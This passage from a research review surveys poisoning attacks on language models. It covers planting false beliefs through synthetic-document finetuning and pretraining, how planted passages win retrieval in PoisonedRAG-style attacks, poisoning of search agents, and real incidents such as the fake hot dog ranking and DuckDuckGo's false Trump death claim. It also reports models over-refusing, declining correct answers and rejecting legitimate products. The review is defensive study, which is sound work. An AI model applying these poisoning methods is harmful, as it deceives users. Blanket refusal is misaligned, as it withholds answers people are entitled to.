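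Only an authoritative document reliably weakened the planted beliefs. When a simulated web search returned a detailed account of the truth, the finetuned models largely gave up the false claim. But when the search returned the false account to the original model, which had never trained on it, that model mostly adopted the claim. The models were following whatever document they were given, so the finetuned models' recovery is little evidence that they can tell true from false.

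Two features of these tests may make the planted beliefs look stronger than they are. The team left out answers that the judge marked as ambiguous, so the reported rates cover only unambiguous answers. The team also refined its method on the same Llama model that it used for most of the results, and some other models scored about 20 points lower on the harder tests. Neither feature would overturn the contrast with prompting.

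Other researchers have had more trouble getting models to act on what they learned. In *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning* (2026), Højmark and Scheurer of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, describe good results from about 9,600 longer documents totalling 20.5 million tokens. They worked mainly with gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, two open models from OpenAI. The models recalled the planted information when asked, but often completed tasks as though they had never trained on it. Tian and Rizoiu found the same gap in their guessing game, where models with a strong preference for a false capital seldom chose it.

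Højmark and Scheurer report that finetuning on documents also made gpt-oss-120b trail off into random tokens or stray web-like text in 2% to 10% of its answers, while Kimi K2.5 almost never did this. An attacker whose documents form a tiny part of a developer's corpus would probably cause no such damage, so looking for it is a poor way to detect a real case.

### Training a model to accept what the prompt asserts

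Claims in a prompt are easy to supply, but models believe them only weakly. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to combine the convenience of prompting with the stronger belief that finetuning produces. They trained one model on synthetic documents about many false facts, with the relevant fact in a special tag before each document. They then put a new false fact in the tag and tested whether the model treated it as its own knowledge. An answer counted towards the belief rate only if it relied on the fact and never mentioned the prompt as its source.

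One of their side experiments varied the number of documents per fact. They trained Qwen3-8B on 40 false facts and tested it on 80 others.

| Documents per training fact | Belief rate for new facts given in the prompt |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.08 |
| 1 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 0.21 |
| 100 | 0.28 |
| 500 | 0.32 |

The accompanying text gives 0.08 as the rate for one document per fact, but the team's results table lists it as the rate for the original model. More importantly, none of these figures measures how many documents it takes to plant a claim, because the model never trained on the 80 facts in the test. It learned from the documents to rely on the tag, and most of the gain from 0.08 to 0.32 came with the first document per fact.

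The habit grew more with the number of facts. With 100 documents per fact, the belief rate for new facts reached 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after 10,000. But these models abandoned their beliefs under pressure more often than models Sutradhar and Roger had finetuned on 10,000 documents about a single fact. Their results on a smaller model thus support Slocum and colleagues' finding that training on documents produces firmer beliefs than supplying the claim with the question.

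### When true and false statements compete

Unlike these two teams, Churina and colleagues included accurate documents on the same subject in the training text. They paired each of 52 simple facts with a false alternative, for example that the fastest animal is the tiger rather than the cheetah, or that hockey players hit a ball rather than a puck. They wrote every version in several styles, from encyclopaedia entry to forum post, and continued the pretraining of four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. In different runs, false versions made up 10%, 50%, 90% or 100% of the passages.

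When 10% of the passages were false, the models gave the false answer in 5% to 9% of cases. At 50% the rate was 27% to 33%, and at 90% or more it exceeded 55%, with a peak of about 64% in the largest model. The share of unclear answers stayed mostly between 25% and 35%, so the false passages led the models to replace correct answers with false ones, not just to become less certain.

The corpus covered only these 52 facts, so a share of 10% here means that one in ten documents on a subject made the false claim. The 0.1% in the pretraining experiments was a share of all tokens. A false claim that appears in 10% of the documents on its subject could be a tiny share of a real corpus, and a claim on an obscure subject could reach 50% of the relevant documents with a handful of pages.

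Beliefs tended to stay the same for long stretches of training and then flip within a few checkpoints, the saved copies of the model that the team tested. Churina and colleagues suggest that the false association builds up unnoticed until it passes a threshold. Part of the abruptness may come from the scoring, though, because a test that records only which answer the model prefers doesn't show that preference steadily weakening, as happened with Tian and Rizoiu's capital cities.

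When the corpus contained only false passages, the change became visible after about 1,000 training steps. Churina and colleagues equate this with 100,000 tokens, but with their batch size it could be up to a million. That is about 2,000 to 20,000 tokens for each of the 52 facts.

Training on the false statements also did unusual damage to the models. In the later stages, models asked to justify a false answer repeated themselves or wrote in fragments. Scores on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, fell sharply, while control runs without false statements lost much less. Scores on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, stayed largely stable, so a developer who used it to check the updated model's truthfulness would have learned little about the 52 facts, even in runs where more than half the answers were false.

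Tian and Rizoiu provide the clearest measurement of how models respond to conflicting true and false statements in their training text. Their text contained 465 true statements about the capital of each of 43 countries. For each of 11 of these countries, they added either 500 or 1,000 statements naming a false capital, so that false statements made up about 21% or 35% of all tokens. With 500 false statements per country, two small Qwen2.5 models each still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases. With 1,000, both preferred the false capital in all 33.

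The crude count from the pretraining experiments describes this surprisingly well. If a model only reproduced the frequencies in its latest training text, the belief score would be

log(465 / 500) ≈ −0.07 with 500 false statements

log(465 / 1,000) ≈ −0.77 with 1,000 false statements

The first value is close to a tie, which matches the models' results. In the smaller model, the false capital led by an average of about 0.1 per token over all 33 cases. The two numbers are this close partly by luck, because a lead per token is not quite the same as a lead for the whole answer. The original pretraining must have included a great many accurate statements about capitals such as Paris, yet they gave the truth hardly any advantage over 500 new sentences. Recent text counted for much more than old text, at least for these small models and at such high doses.

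A developer who discovers the problem late may be able to correct a model's false answers, but corrected answers are weak evidence that the model is sound. When Tian and Rizoiu continued to train poisoned models on text that left out the affected countries, the false answers did not fade, and in one set of runs they rose from 121 to 146 of 165 prompts. Training on the correct capitals restored the correct answers. However, when false statements had originally replaced the true ones, the corrected models still failed at the guessing game. They found the right card only 10.8% of the time, compared with 12.5% expected from chance and 88.4% for models that had never been poisoned. When the false statements had been added to the true ones, accuracy fell only from 88.8% to 82.7%.

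General benchmarks were also a poor warning of false training data. A larger model, Qwen3.5-9B, lost 4.39 points on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, after training on false capitals. A matched model trained on true capitals lost only 0.31 points less, a difference within the noise, so the loss came from the narrow training rather than the falsehood.

### Rare facts and famous ones

Obscure facts should be easier to overwrite than famous ones, simply because they are mentioned less often. Peng, Wu and Chen (2025), in *Swallowing the Poison Pills*, tested this by changing specific facts in training data and report 54.6% more retrieval inaccuracy for rarely mentioned knowledge than for dominant topics. They suggest that models store well-known facts more redundantly, so a localised change leaves more of the original intact.

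Churina and colleagues found the opposite. The models shifted further towards the false answer on concrete, frequently mentioned facts than on specialised or time-bound ones. The same questions were the most and least vulnerable across several model sizes and learning rates, so the pattern is unlikely to be due to chance.

The two results may not measure the same thing. Most of the 52 facts come from a list of general knowledge questions, and even the chemistry items include familiar facts such as the atomic number of gold, so the range from famous to obscure is narrow. The false alternatives also differed, since "tiger" is a common word and a natural wrong answer to a question about fast animals, whereas a wrong atomic number is one arbitrary figure among many. If "tiger" started with a higher probability than the wrong number, the plausibility result of Slocum and colleagues would predict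 a larger shift for reasons unrelated to fame.

The evidence slightly favours the view that rare facts are more vulnerable. A direct test by Peng and colleagues supports it, as does the link with prior probability. But without a count of the accurate documents on each fact in the original training data, "rare" and "well known" remain the researchers' own categories.

### The doses side by side

The table lists the doses per claim. The document counts for Churina and colleagues are averages calculated from 12,000 training steps of four passages each. The table includes Sutradhar and Roger's experiment for comparison, although it measured belief in facts other than those in the documents.

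| Source and model | Kind of claim | Competing true text in the new corpus | Dose per claim | Measure and result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slocum and colleagues, Llama 3.3 70B | Detailed false stories, plausible to egregious | None added | 2,000 to 10,000 documents (1 to 5 million tokens) | Judged answers to open questions: belief usually emerges |
| Højmark and Scheurer, gpt-oss-20b and 120b | Invented background for safety tests | None reported | About 9,600 documents (20.5 million tokens) | Good recall when asked, often no effect on tasks |
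| Churina and colleagues, Qwen2.5, 0.5 to 7 billion parameters | Single simple facts | 90%, 50%, 10% or 0% of passages | 10%, 50%, 90% or 100% of passages (about 90, 460, 830 or 920) | False answers: 5–9%, 27–33%, then over 55% for the two highest doses |
| Tian and Rizoiu, Qwen2.5, 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters | False capital cities | 465 sentences per country | 500 or 1,000 sentences (about 21% or 35% of all tokens) | False capital more probable in 18 of 33 cases, then in all |
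| Sutradhar and Roger, Qwen3-8B | 40 varied false facts | None added | 1, 100 or 500 documents | Belief in 80 other facts given in the prompt: 0.21, 0.28, 0.32 |

Measured in tokens, the gap is at least fiftyfold. Tian and Rizoiu's sentences were 8 to 20 tokens long, so 1,000 of them contain at most 20,000 tokens, while Slocum and colleagues needed at least a million. Much of the difference arises because a short sentence contains little besides the claim, whereas a 500-token document surrounds it with other material. The claims also differ, because a model has to change only one association to prefer one city over another, but a story about methane and Roman concrete has a mechanism, a mineral and consequences for the strength of old buildings.

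The tests also differed in how strict they were. A false capital counted once it was slightly more probable than the true one. Slocum and colleagues examined the model's answers to open questions, a test that requires a much clearer preference. Even 1,000 sentences were a weak dose by the standard of the guessing game.

The number of false documents needed also depends on how the developer trains the model. When Slocum and colleagues reduced the trainable weights to the minimum, a single pass over 40,000 documents worked much less well, but ten passes restored a strong belief. For all these reasons, no entry in the table is a general threshold for planting a false fact. The 250-document figure from Souly and colleagues' backdoor experiment is not comparable, because nothing else in the corpus competed with the trigger.

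The main uncertainty for someone trying to poison a developer's next round of continued pretraining is how much the other text will dilute the false documents. In a corpus of a billion tokens, 1 to 5 million false tokens would be 0.1% to 0.5% of the text, a far smaller share than in any of these experiments. Slocum and colleagues found that adding more ordinary web text to 8,000 false documents left the belief intact in a small model, which suggests that unrelated text offers little protection. Accurate text on the same subject appears to offer much more, since 465 true sentences were enough to offset 500 false ones. A model trained on a medical corpus should therefore be hard to mislead about a standard treatment covered in thousands of papers, but much easier to mislead about a drug that only a few papers mention.

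## False documents planted in retrieval systems

A retrieval system gives the model only a few passages per question, often five or ten, however large the collection is. A planted claim therefore competes mainly with those passages and with what the model learned in training. Experiments with planted documents require no training, so researchers can test hundreds of questions on several models at little cost.

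### How a planted passage reaches the model

A common type of retriever uses an encoder, a model that turns a text into a list of numbers called an embedding. Texts on similar subjects get similar lists. The system then scores every passage against the question. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, used the dot product as the score:

similarity = q₁t₁ + q₂t₂ + … + qₙtₙ

Here the q's are the numbers in the question's embedding, and the t's are the numbers in the passage's embedding. The system gives the model the question and the k passages with the highest scores.

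The invented example below uses embeddings of two numbers, which stand roughly for Roman building and the chemistry of gases. Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers with no simple meaning. The question in the example is "Which gas helps Roman concrete to heal?", and its embedding is (0.8, 0.6).

| Passage | Embedding | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate account of how the concrete heals | (0.8, 0.5) | 0.94 |
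| Planted page that names methane | (0.7, 0.6) | 0.92 |
| Accurate page on Roman mortar | (0.9, 0.2) | 0.84 |
| Guide to Roman aqueducts | (0.9, 0.0) | 0.72 |
| Article on methane from cattle | (0.0, 0.9) | 0.54 |

If the system fetches two passages, the model reads one accurate account and one false one, so the planted page makes up half of what it reads even though it may be one among several million. Another three million pages about football or cattle would score too low to displace it, but two more planted pages with scores above 0.94 would push out the accurate account. The score reflects subject matter rather than truth, so swapping one gas for another in the text hardly changes it.

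Zou and colleagues derive two conditions for a successful attack. The retriever must fetch the planted passage, and the passage must then sway the answer. In terms of probabilities:

P(planted answer) = P(fetched) × P(planted answer, if fetched)

PoisonedRAG tested 100 questions from each of three public collections, which held 2.7, 5.2 and 8.8 million passages. For each question, it chose a false answer and planted five passages that supported it. The system then retrieved five passages to answer the question. With Google's PaLM 2 as the model, the system gave the planted answer to 97%, 99% and 91% of the questions. With seven other models, including GPT-4, it did so for between 88% and 98%.

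Further comparisons show why both conditions matter. Passages that matched the question but made no false claim filled all five places, yet the planted answer appeared in only 2% to 6% of responses. Plain false passages, with nothing added to help the retriever find them, filled 48%, 99% and 36% of the places in the three collections and produced the planted answer for 69%, 100% and 57% of the questions. These come closest to a semantically clean falsehood.

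The headline success rates come from a setup that favored the attacker. The attacker planted five passages and the system fetched five, so the model often received no accurate text. The attack succeeded less often when the system fetched more than five passages, because the additional ones were not planted.

### One passage instead of five

A single planted passage usually leaves room for accurate ones among the retrieved results, but it can still mislead the model. In *SilentRetrieval*, Qian (2026) planted one passage per question and misled a small Llama model on 57.5% of questions with a collection of 361,000 passages and on 54.8% with one of 8.8 million. *ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates from 61% to 91% across three collections and four small models. *One Shot Dominance* (Chang, Li and colleagues, 2025), which covered six models, found that a single document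 can also mislead models on questions that require several linked facts.

| Source | Clean passages in the collection | Planted passages per question | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | 2.7, 5.2 and 8.8 million | 5 | 97%, 99% and 91% |
| Qian | 361,000 and 8.8 million | 1 | 57.5% and 54.8% |
| Lu and colleagues | About 120, 200 and 9,139 | 1 | 86–91%, 74–80% and 61–63% |

The highest rates for a single planted passage come from tiny collections. Lu and colleagues started with the same three public collections as Zou and colleagues, but for their main results they indexed only the clean passages linked to the test questions. Their planted passages competed with few others, so these rates are weak evidence of what would happen in a collection of millions.

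Qian also repeated the PoisonedRAG attack with one passage per question, and it succeeded 48.2% of the time, compared with 97% in the original. Part of the difference comes from the scoring. Zou and colleagues counted a success whenever the planted answer appeared in the response, while Qian had GPT-4 judge whether the response endorsed that answer. Under the looser rule, Qian's attack would have scored 64.3%.

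The best evidence on collection size comes from a series of tests in which Qian enlarged the collection from 100,000 to 21 million passages. The planted passage reached the top ten results for 86.4% of questions in the smallest collection and 74.2% in the largest. The attack's success rate fell by less than a third, from 59.8% to 41.5%. Most of the added passages were sampled from Wikipedia in general, so few would have answered the test questions. Millions of pages on the same subject would probably have protected the model better.

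Facts a model learned in training also offer some protection. In about 18% of the cases where Qian's attack failed, the question concerned a well-established constant such as the speed of light, and the model gave the answer it had learned in training. An attack using a false claim about the chemistry of Roman concrete would probably succeed more often.

Many planted passages in these experiments do not read like normal prose. In Qian's tests, human annotators flagged 56.7% of the PoisonedRAG passages as suspicious, compared with 7.3% of ordinary passages. They flagged 14.7% of Qian's own passages, which were more fluent. With 150 passages of each type, the difference between Qian's passages and ordinary ones was not statistically significant.

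### Repeating the false answer or declining to answer

Models respond very differently to planted passages. In *Needle-in-RAG*, a study of how to trace false answers to the text responsible, Cui and Liu (2026) tested six models against five kinds of attack on two public collections. They sorted the responses into those that repeated a planted answer, those that declined to answer, and all others. The table gives the lowest and highest rates across the five attacks.

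| Model | Repeats, Natural Questions | Declines, Natural Questions | Repeats, MS MARCO | Declines, MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma (7 billion parameters) | 86–95% | 0–2% | 51–69% | 1–3% |
| Gemma 3 (4 billion) | 82–93% | 0–2% | 52–58% | 1–5% |
| Llama 3 (8 billion) | 72–92% | 0–12% | 50–65% | 2–10% |
| Qwen2.5 (7 billion) | 40–86% | 8–55% | 42–57% | 8–23% |
| GPT-4o mini | 48–57% | 34–49% | 32–40% | 21–38% |
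| GPT-5-mini | 3–6% | 93–97% | 3–10% | 88–95% |

The four open-weight models mostly repeated the planted answer, while GPT-5-mini almost always declined. Those four models are also small and older than GPT-5-mini, so open weights may not explain the difference.

GPT-5-mini's refusals to answer prevented most false answers, but also nearly all correct ones. The third group, which includes correct answers, never exceeded 2% of its responses. Someone who asks about Roman concrete and gets no answer avoids the methane claim but still does not know which gas is involved. These figures all come from poisoned collections, so they do not show how often the model would decline when every passage is accurate. If it did so often, users would lose many good answers for each false one avoided.

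Declining to answer also gives some attackers what they want. Cui and Liu cite earlier work in which a single "blocker" document made a system refuse to answer particular questions. A company could hide a safety warning about its product by making an assistant refuse questions about it, without getting the assistant to repeat a lie.

### Assistants that run their own searches

Newer assistants search repeatedly, read the results and decide when they have enough information. More reading gives them more chances to find a contradiction, provided they keep looking after finding an apparent answer. *DRNOISE* (2026) tests this with 100 tasks whose true answer does not appear in any single document. In one task, the agent must find the supplier that held a current safety certificate and delivered all three March shipments on time. Two separate sets of records lead to the right supplier. The poisoned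 version adds one short trade article that names a different supplier.

| Model | Correct without the false page | Correct with the false page |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% |

The agents often fetched true records and still gave the article's answer. A simple model in the same work shows how this can happen to an agent that has all the necessary skills. Suppose that refuting the false claim takes m further steps and that, having seen the claim, the agent stops with probability s before each one. It then gives the false answer with probability

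1 − (1 − s)^m

A hypothetical agent with a 20% chance of stopping before each of five steps stops too early 67% of the time. This is the only reason it fails, since it solves every clean task and never repeats a claim it has refuted. Some real agents also kept the false answer even after a search had returned the decisive record.

*DRNOISE* favours the false page, which answers the question directly, while the truth takes several steps to work out. *Synthetic Web* (Shah and Ozgur, 2026) also makes the truth harder to find, because no single article contains the complete answer. It uses 15,476 articles from four invented worlds, so models cannot rely on memory. When one false article appeared first in the initial search results, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2% and o3's from 48.4% to 16.7%. GPT-5 made only slightly more searches and page reads per question (6.61, up from 6.45), and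 the models remained confident in their wrong answers. People using the same search tool got 98% right without the false article and 93% with it, though that sample was small and came from one world.

Shah and Ozgur suspect that models place too much trust in the top result, but they tested no other position. Zhu, Li and colleagues varied the position in *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) and found almost no effect. They gave 100 research tasks to six pairings of agent software and model, then counted how many final reports endorsed a false conclusion. The share was 66.2% when the false documents were near the top of the search results and 64.5% when they were near the bottom.

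Timing mattered far more. The false conclusion appeared in 40.5% of reports when the agents saw the documents before starting their research, and in 85.5% when they saw them just before writing. Agents that saw the documents earlier evidently had some chance to correct or discard the claim as they did their research.

One document raised the adoption rate from zero to 54.7% on average, and two to five documents raised it only to between 58% and 61%. Gemini Deep Research, a commercial product, adopted the claim in 27% of reports with one document and 54% with three. It received the documents through an interface for the user's own files, which may have made them look more trustworthy than web pages.

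The same model could judge a document false when asked to check it and still rely on it when writing a report. Zhu and colleagues kept only documents that five models with web search had all judged false, and three of those models also powered the agents. Telling the agents to verify their evidence reduced adoption in one of the two software systems from 60–76% to 37–57%.

Tests with real search results produced much lower rates. Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, added planted pages to saved Google results for questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology. They counted an attack as successful when the agent recommended the attacker's chosen product or service. Across 13 models, the success rate ranged from 0.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash, with GPT-5.4-mini at 0.8%. The open-weight models Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek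 V4 Pro had rates below 10%, lower than any of the three Gemini models, so open weights alone do not make a model vulnerable to these attacks.

Success in this test rose with the number of different sources that agreed, but repeating the same source had no such effect. This seems to conflict with the finding that one document is usually enough for a research report. Competing evidence may explain the difference, since a page that recommends an unknown product competes with several real pages that recommend others, while an invented research finding may have no direct competitor. This would also explain why GPT-5.4 did so badly on *DRNOISE* while a smaller model in the same family was nearly immune here, although the tests also differed in model and agent software.

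Caution again led to errors in a side experiment on add-on software for AI agents, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected OpenClaw, a legitimate product, in eight of ten cases without any planted pages. GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5, by contrast, accepted fabricated add-ons in 17 of 18 cases when several planted sources agreed. A low success rate for attackers therefore doesn't by itself show that a model can tell planted pages from honest ones, since the model may reject both.

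### From test collections to real search engines

In most of these experiments, the attacker knows the question in advance and writes a passage for it, but real users word their questions in many ways. When Qian required the false answer to survive three rephrasings of the question, the attack's success rate with the Llama model fell from 57.5% to 38.9%. Research agents also write their own search queries, which an outsider cannot predict exactly.

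Attackers may not need to predict the questions users will ask. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, studied 176 questions in 11 groups of related topics. Pages on sites with user-written content made up 17% to 23% of the addresses that three open research agents fetched, and 12.1% of the citations in commercial systems. The agents returned to a fairly small set of these pages for many questions on a topic, so text on one page could affect answers to questions its author never saw.

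Some attacks also depend on knowledge of the retriever. Qian optimised passages against one open retriever, where the success rate was 57.5%. Average success fell to 39.3% when the same passages were tried on five other retrievers. On the original system, success fell to 41.5% after adding keyword search and a second model that reads each passage together with the question. Commercial search engines can use many more signals, including links between sites and a site's history.

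The tests of search agents mostly skip the step of getting a false page past a live search engine's spam filters. Shah and Ozgur forced the false article into first place, and Chen and colleagues assumed that the attacker already had a place in the results. The rates they report therefore apply only once a false page is among the results.

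## Planted claims observed on the public web

The laboratory experiments all began with the false text already in place. On the public web, someone first has to get it past moderators, crawlers and filters, or into the top search results. Researchers have measured parts of this process, and journalists have documented cases in which an assistant repeated a claim someone had made up. Most of these cases involve retrieval. It is much harder to see from outside whether a commercial model learned something different during training.

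### From a comment section to a training corpus

Graf and colleagues made their estimate for planted comments with a method they call HalfLife. The 0.13% given earlier is the product of three shares: 3.4% of pages have comments, 71.9% of planted comments survive text extraction, and 5.5% of those pass the filters.

The filters removed most of the pages for reasons that had little to do with the planted text. Rules on length, symbols and repetition kept 28.8% of the pages, the language filter kept 40.4% of those, and the quality classifier kept 47.1% of what was left. Of the pages with their original comments, 7.2% passed all three filters, not much more than the 5.5% of pages with planted comments.

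These filters score a whole page, so a well-written article can help a false comment below it get through. One page included a test comment stating that gravity does not exist in Australia, and the page scored almost 300 times the quality classifier's minimum. When the team had GPT-4.1 revise its comments over several rounds, they did not survive filtering significantly more often, presumably because survival depends mainly on the rest of the page.

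The comparison with Wikipedia, which contributes 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, is only approximate. It may overstate the effect of planted comments, because each has only a few dozen words, whereas a Wikipedia editor can rewrite a whole article. It may also understate the effect, because the 0.13% is a share of all crawled pages. The filters discard most of those pages, so the affected ones would make up a larger share of the remaining text.

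A bigger uncertainty is whether the comment would appear on a live site. The team tested posting only on its own copies of common website software, without moderators or much of the usual spam protection. In a larger count of 372,883 pages with comment systems, only 84,429 (23%) accepted posts from people without an account. If the same share applied to the 3.4%, comments posted without an account would be accepted on about 0.03% of pages, less than Wikipedia's share.

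At the original rate of 0.13%, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages, many of them without a comment section, to place the 250 poisoned documents that can install a backdoor. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automation.

In the team's test of machine rewriting, GPT-4o mini rephrased about 250 to 310 documents for each type of attack. The rewrites kept 65.3% of the planted claims that one thing is better than a similar one. They kept only 1.2% of the random characters meant to teach a model to produce gibberish, and 6.7% of the trigger strings meant to unlock unsafe answers.

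Nearly half of the surviving claims also lost their question-and-answer layout, the feature a filter could find most easily. Rewriting can therefore turn a clumsy planted comment into something close to a semantically clean falsehood. Rewriting may also weaken the comment, since plain text without labels left no measurable preference in the team's largest model after instruction tuning.

Advertisements offered no comparable route into the corpus. The team found no text advertisements in more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 stored pages, because the advertising content loads only when a browser runs the page's scripts. A second crawl ran the scripts on 10,000 pages and still captured no text written by an advertiser.

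### Telling retrieval from training

An assistant may repeat a planted claim because it just fetched the page or because the claim was in its training text. Timing is often the best clue, because a search engine can index a new page within hours, whereas a developer usually needs months to collect text, train a model and release it. An answer that links to the planted page, or that changes soon after the page does, also suggests retrieval. Asking the same question with web search turned off would be a stronger test.

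A false answer alone is not evidence that someone planted a claim, and an investigator has to find the planted document before blaming it. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes research at Washington University in St. Louis on AI Overviews, the summaries Google places above its search results. About one in nine factual claims in them had no support in the cited sources. Most of these claims had no citation, but a small fraction were fabricated.

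### A contest that never took place

In February 2026 Thomas Germain, a technology journalist at the BBC, tested how easily a false page could change chatbots' answers. Germain spent 20 minutes on a page for a personal website that ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. The page cited a nonexistent championship in South Dakota and put Germain first. Schneier (2026) quotes Germain's account of the results in *Poisoning AI Training Data*. Within 24 hours ChatGPT, Google's Gemini app and AI Overviews were repeating the ranking, though Anthropic's Claude was not fooled. Some answers mentioned that the page might be a joke. Germain then added a line saying it was not satire, and for a while the chatbots seemed to take it more seriously.

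Despite the title of Schneier's post, this is a case of retrieval, because no developer trains and releases a new model in a day. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out that Google's search data for the topic is a flat line, which makes the topic easy to dominate. Germain's page had almost no competition, much like the planted passages in PoisonedRAG, which could fill every place in the results.

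Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider tried to imitate Germain by publishing a page about winning a supposed later contest in Paris, but the chatbot still named Germain as champion. In Scientific American's interview *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain attributes this mainly to the BBC's own article and a few blog posts, which had repeated Germain's earlier claim, although the BBC article made clear that it was untrue. A single failed attempt could have many causes, but this explanation fits Chen and colleagues' finding that planted recommendations succeed more often when different sources agree.

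Coverage of a hoax can also correct it. On 25 February a reader of Schneier's post asked the chatbot Grok about the contest and posted the reply, which described Germain as the "self-proclaimed" champion and the article as a deliberate fake. By then several news sites had written about the experiment, so a search could return the explanation along with the claim.

Germain had planted a second page, about invented police officers famous for hula-hooping on duty. When the interviewer from Scientific American searched for them during the recording, Google's AI Overview named two of the officers and described their feats. Google and OpenAI had already told Germain that they knew of the problem and were working on it.

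Companies use the same method to sell things. Germain mentions a study in which ChatGPT, asked for the best product, cited a company's own blog in about 44% of cases, with the company ranked first. 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* reports that Reddit moderators and Wikipedia editors have noticed a large amount of promotional text meant to influence AI answers. Most of this text is slanted opinion, but Germain also found AI answers about a medical product that relied on a fake study the company had put online. A patient would find that study much harder to recognise as false than the claim about a hot dog championship.

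### A false report of a president's death

In June 2026 the search engine DuckDuckGo showed some users a false claim that Donald Trump had died of rabies on 7 June. The claim appeared in Search Assist, a feature that writes short answers above the search results. The news site Futurism reported it first, according to Tom's Guide's *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies*. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* (2026) records that the answer cited two sources, a false article on a site called WKNA49 and an unrelated ABC News report.

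In *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died*, Dellinger (2026) traces the story to r/poisonai, a Reddit group that invents misinformation for AI models to pick up. Its roughly 45,000 members had been posting for some time about the supposed death of Vice President JD Vance from the same disease. Dellinger attributes the answer partly to this campaign and partly to the AI system, which connected unrelated sources. The ABC News report was about an Ohio man who had died of rabies, but to a user who didn't open the links, it would have looked like confirmation from a well-known broadcaster.

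The planted article falsely reported Vance's death, but anyone who read it would have recognised it as a joke. A passage quoted in AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* gives his age at death as 205 and cites medical advice written in red crayon on a colouring sheet. Search Assist condensed the article into a neutral summary with headings for the date and circumstances of death, leaving out most of the signs that would have warned a reader.

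OECD's *DuckDuckGo AI Spreads False Trump Death Story After Reddit Data Poisoning* (2026), an entry with an AI-generated summary, is probably wrong to attribute DuckDuckGo's false answer to poisoned training data. DuckDuckGo's help pages explain that Search Assist scans the web for relevant content, generates an answer from it and links to one or two sources. The death had supposedly happened less than three weeks before the answer made the news on 25 June. Anthropic, Mistral and OpenAI, whose models DuckDuckGo uses, are unlikely to have collected the story, trained on it and released new models in that time.

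Whether a planted claim is in a model's weights affects what a company can do about the error. DuckDuckGo said that someone had "deliberately tricked" Search Assist, corrected the result and planned further updates. If the claim had been in the models' weights, DuckDuckGo could have blocked the answer, but only the companies that train the models could have removed the claim from them.

### Invented identities and phone numbers

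In *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women*, Dupré (1 September 2026) reported an FBI case against an Oregon man who allegedly used manipulated AI Overviews to convince women that he played American football in the NFL. He and a partner are said to have defrauded dozens of women of $1.3 million.

Later that month, Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* (2026) reported that ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI search were directing customers to fake call centres that posed as airlines, travel platforms and banks. One used Lufthansa's name.

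The NFL case almost certainly involved retrieval, because AI Overviews draw on search results. Retrieval is also the more likely explanation in the call-centre case, although a chatbot could in principle have learned a false number in training.

Both cases resemble the subtle falsehoods in the experiments more than the hot dog and rabies cases do. A page that gives a false support number for an airline can be accurate in every other respect, and its wording doesn't show that the number is false. Few other pages may contradict such claims, since few independent sites cover one company's support line or the sporting career of a private individual.

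These incidents became public because the answer was ridiculous, the person who planted the claim explained the trick, or somebody lost money. A false detail about the chemistry of Roman concrete would probably not attract that attention. The known cases show that planting a claim can work, but they can't show how often it happens or how many subtle claims have gone unnoticed.

### Propaganda written for chatbots

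Governments have the money to plant text on a larger scale. Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* (2026) describes an Israeli-funded website that posed as an American think tank and, according to The Guardian, was meant to make chatbots produce pro-Israel arguments. In nine days it published about a hundred reports totaling more than half a million words. Seventy-three appeared within two days, and none had a named author. Nick Cleveland-Stout of the Quincy Institute, which studies foreign policy, found that an advertising firm had created the site and received nearly a million dollars from the Israeli government through subcontracts.

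Half a million words are roughly 670,000 tokens. That is more than the 420,000 tokens that were enough for a backdoor in the experiments of Souly and colleagues, but less than the one to five million per claim that Slocum and colleagues needed to create a false belief in a finished model. The reports also argued for a political position rather than planting one specific false fact. A column in Columbia Journalism Review warns that such text becomes part of a model's training data, where its source disappears. This could happen, but the column doesn't compare any chatbot's answers before and after the campaign, and the amount of text a campaign produces is little evidence of its effect.

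In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, audited six chatbots' answers to questions about 15 false stories spread by Russia, China, Iran or groups aligned with them. The stories first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026. For each story, the researchers wrote a neutral question, such as whether the event had happened, and a leading question that assumed it had. On average, the chatbots debunked the false story about three-quarters of the time.

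An answer counted as a debunk only if it corrected the claim at the start, analysed it accurately and reached the right conclusion. An answer that did only some of this counted as muddled. When asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed the claim to the magazine Le Point, which had never published it. The claim came from a video that imitated the magazine. Meta AI said only in the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation.

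With 30 questions and six chatbots, there were 180 answers, of which about 45 were not clear debunks. That is enough for a rough average but not for a ranking of the chatbots. If a chatbot's true success rate is 75%, the standard error over 30 independent questions is

√(0.75 × 0.25 ÷ 30) ≈ 0.079

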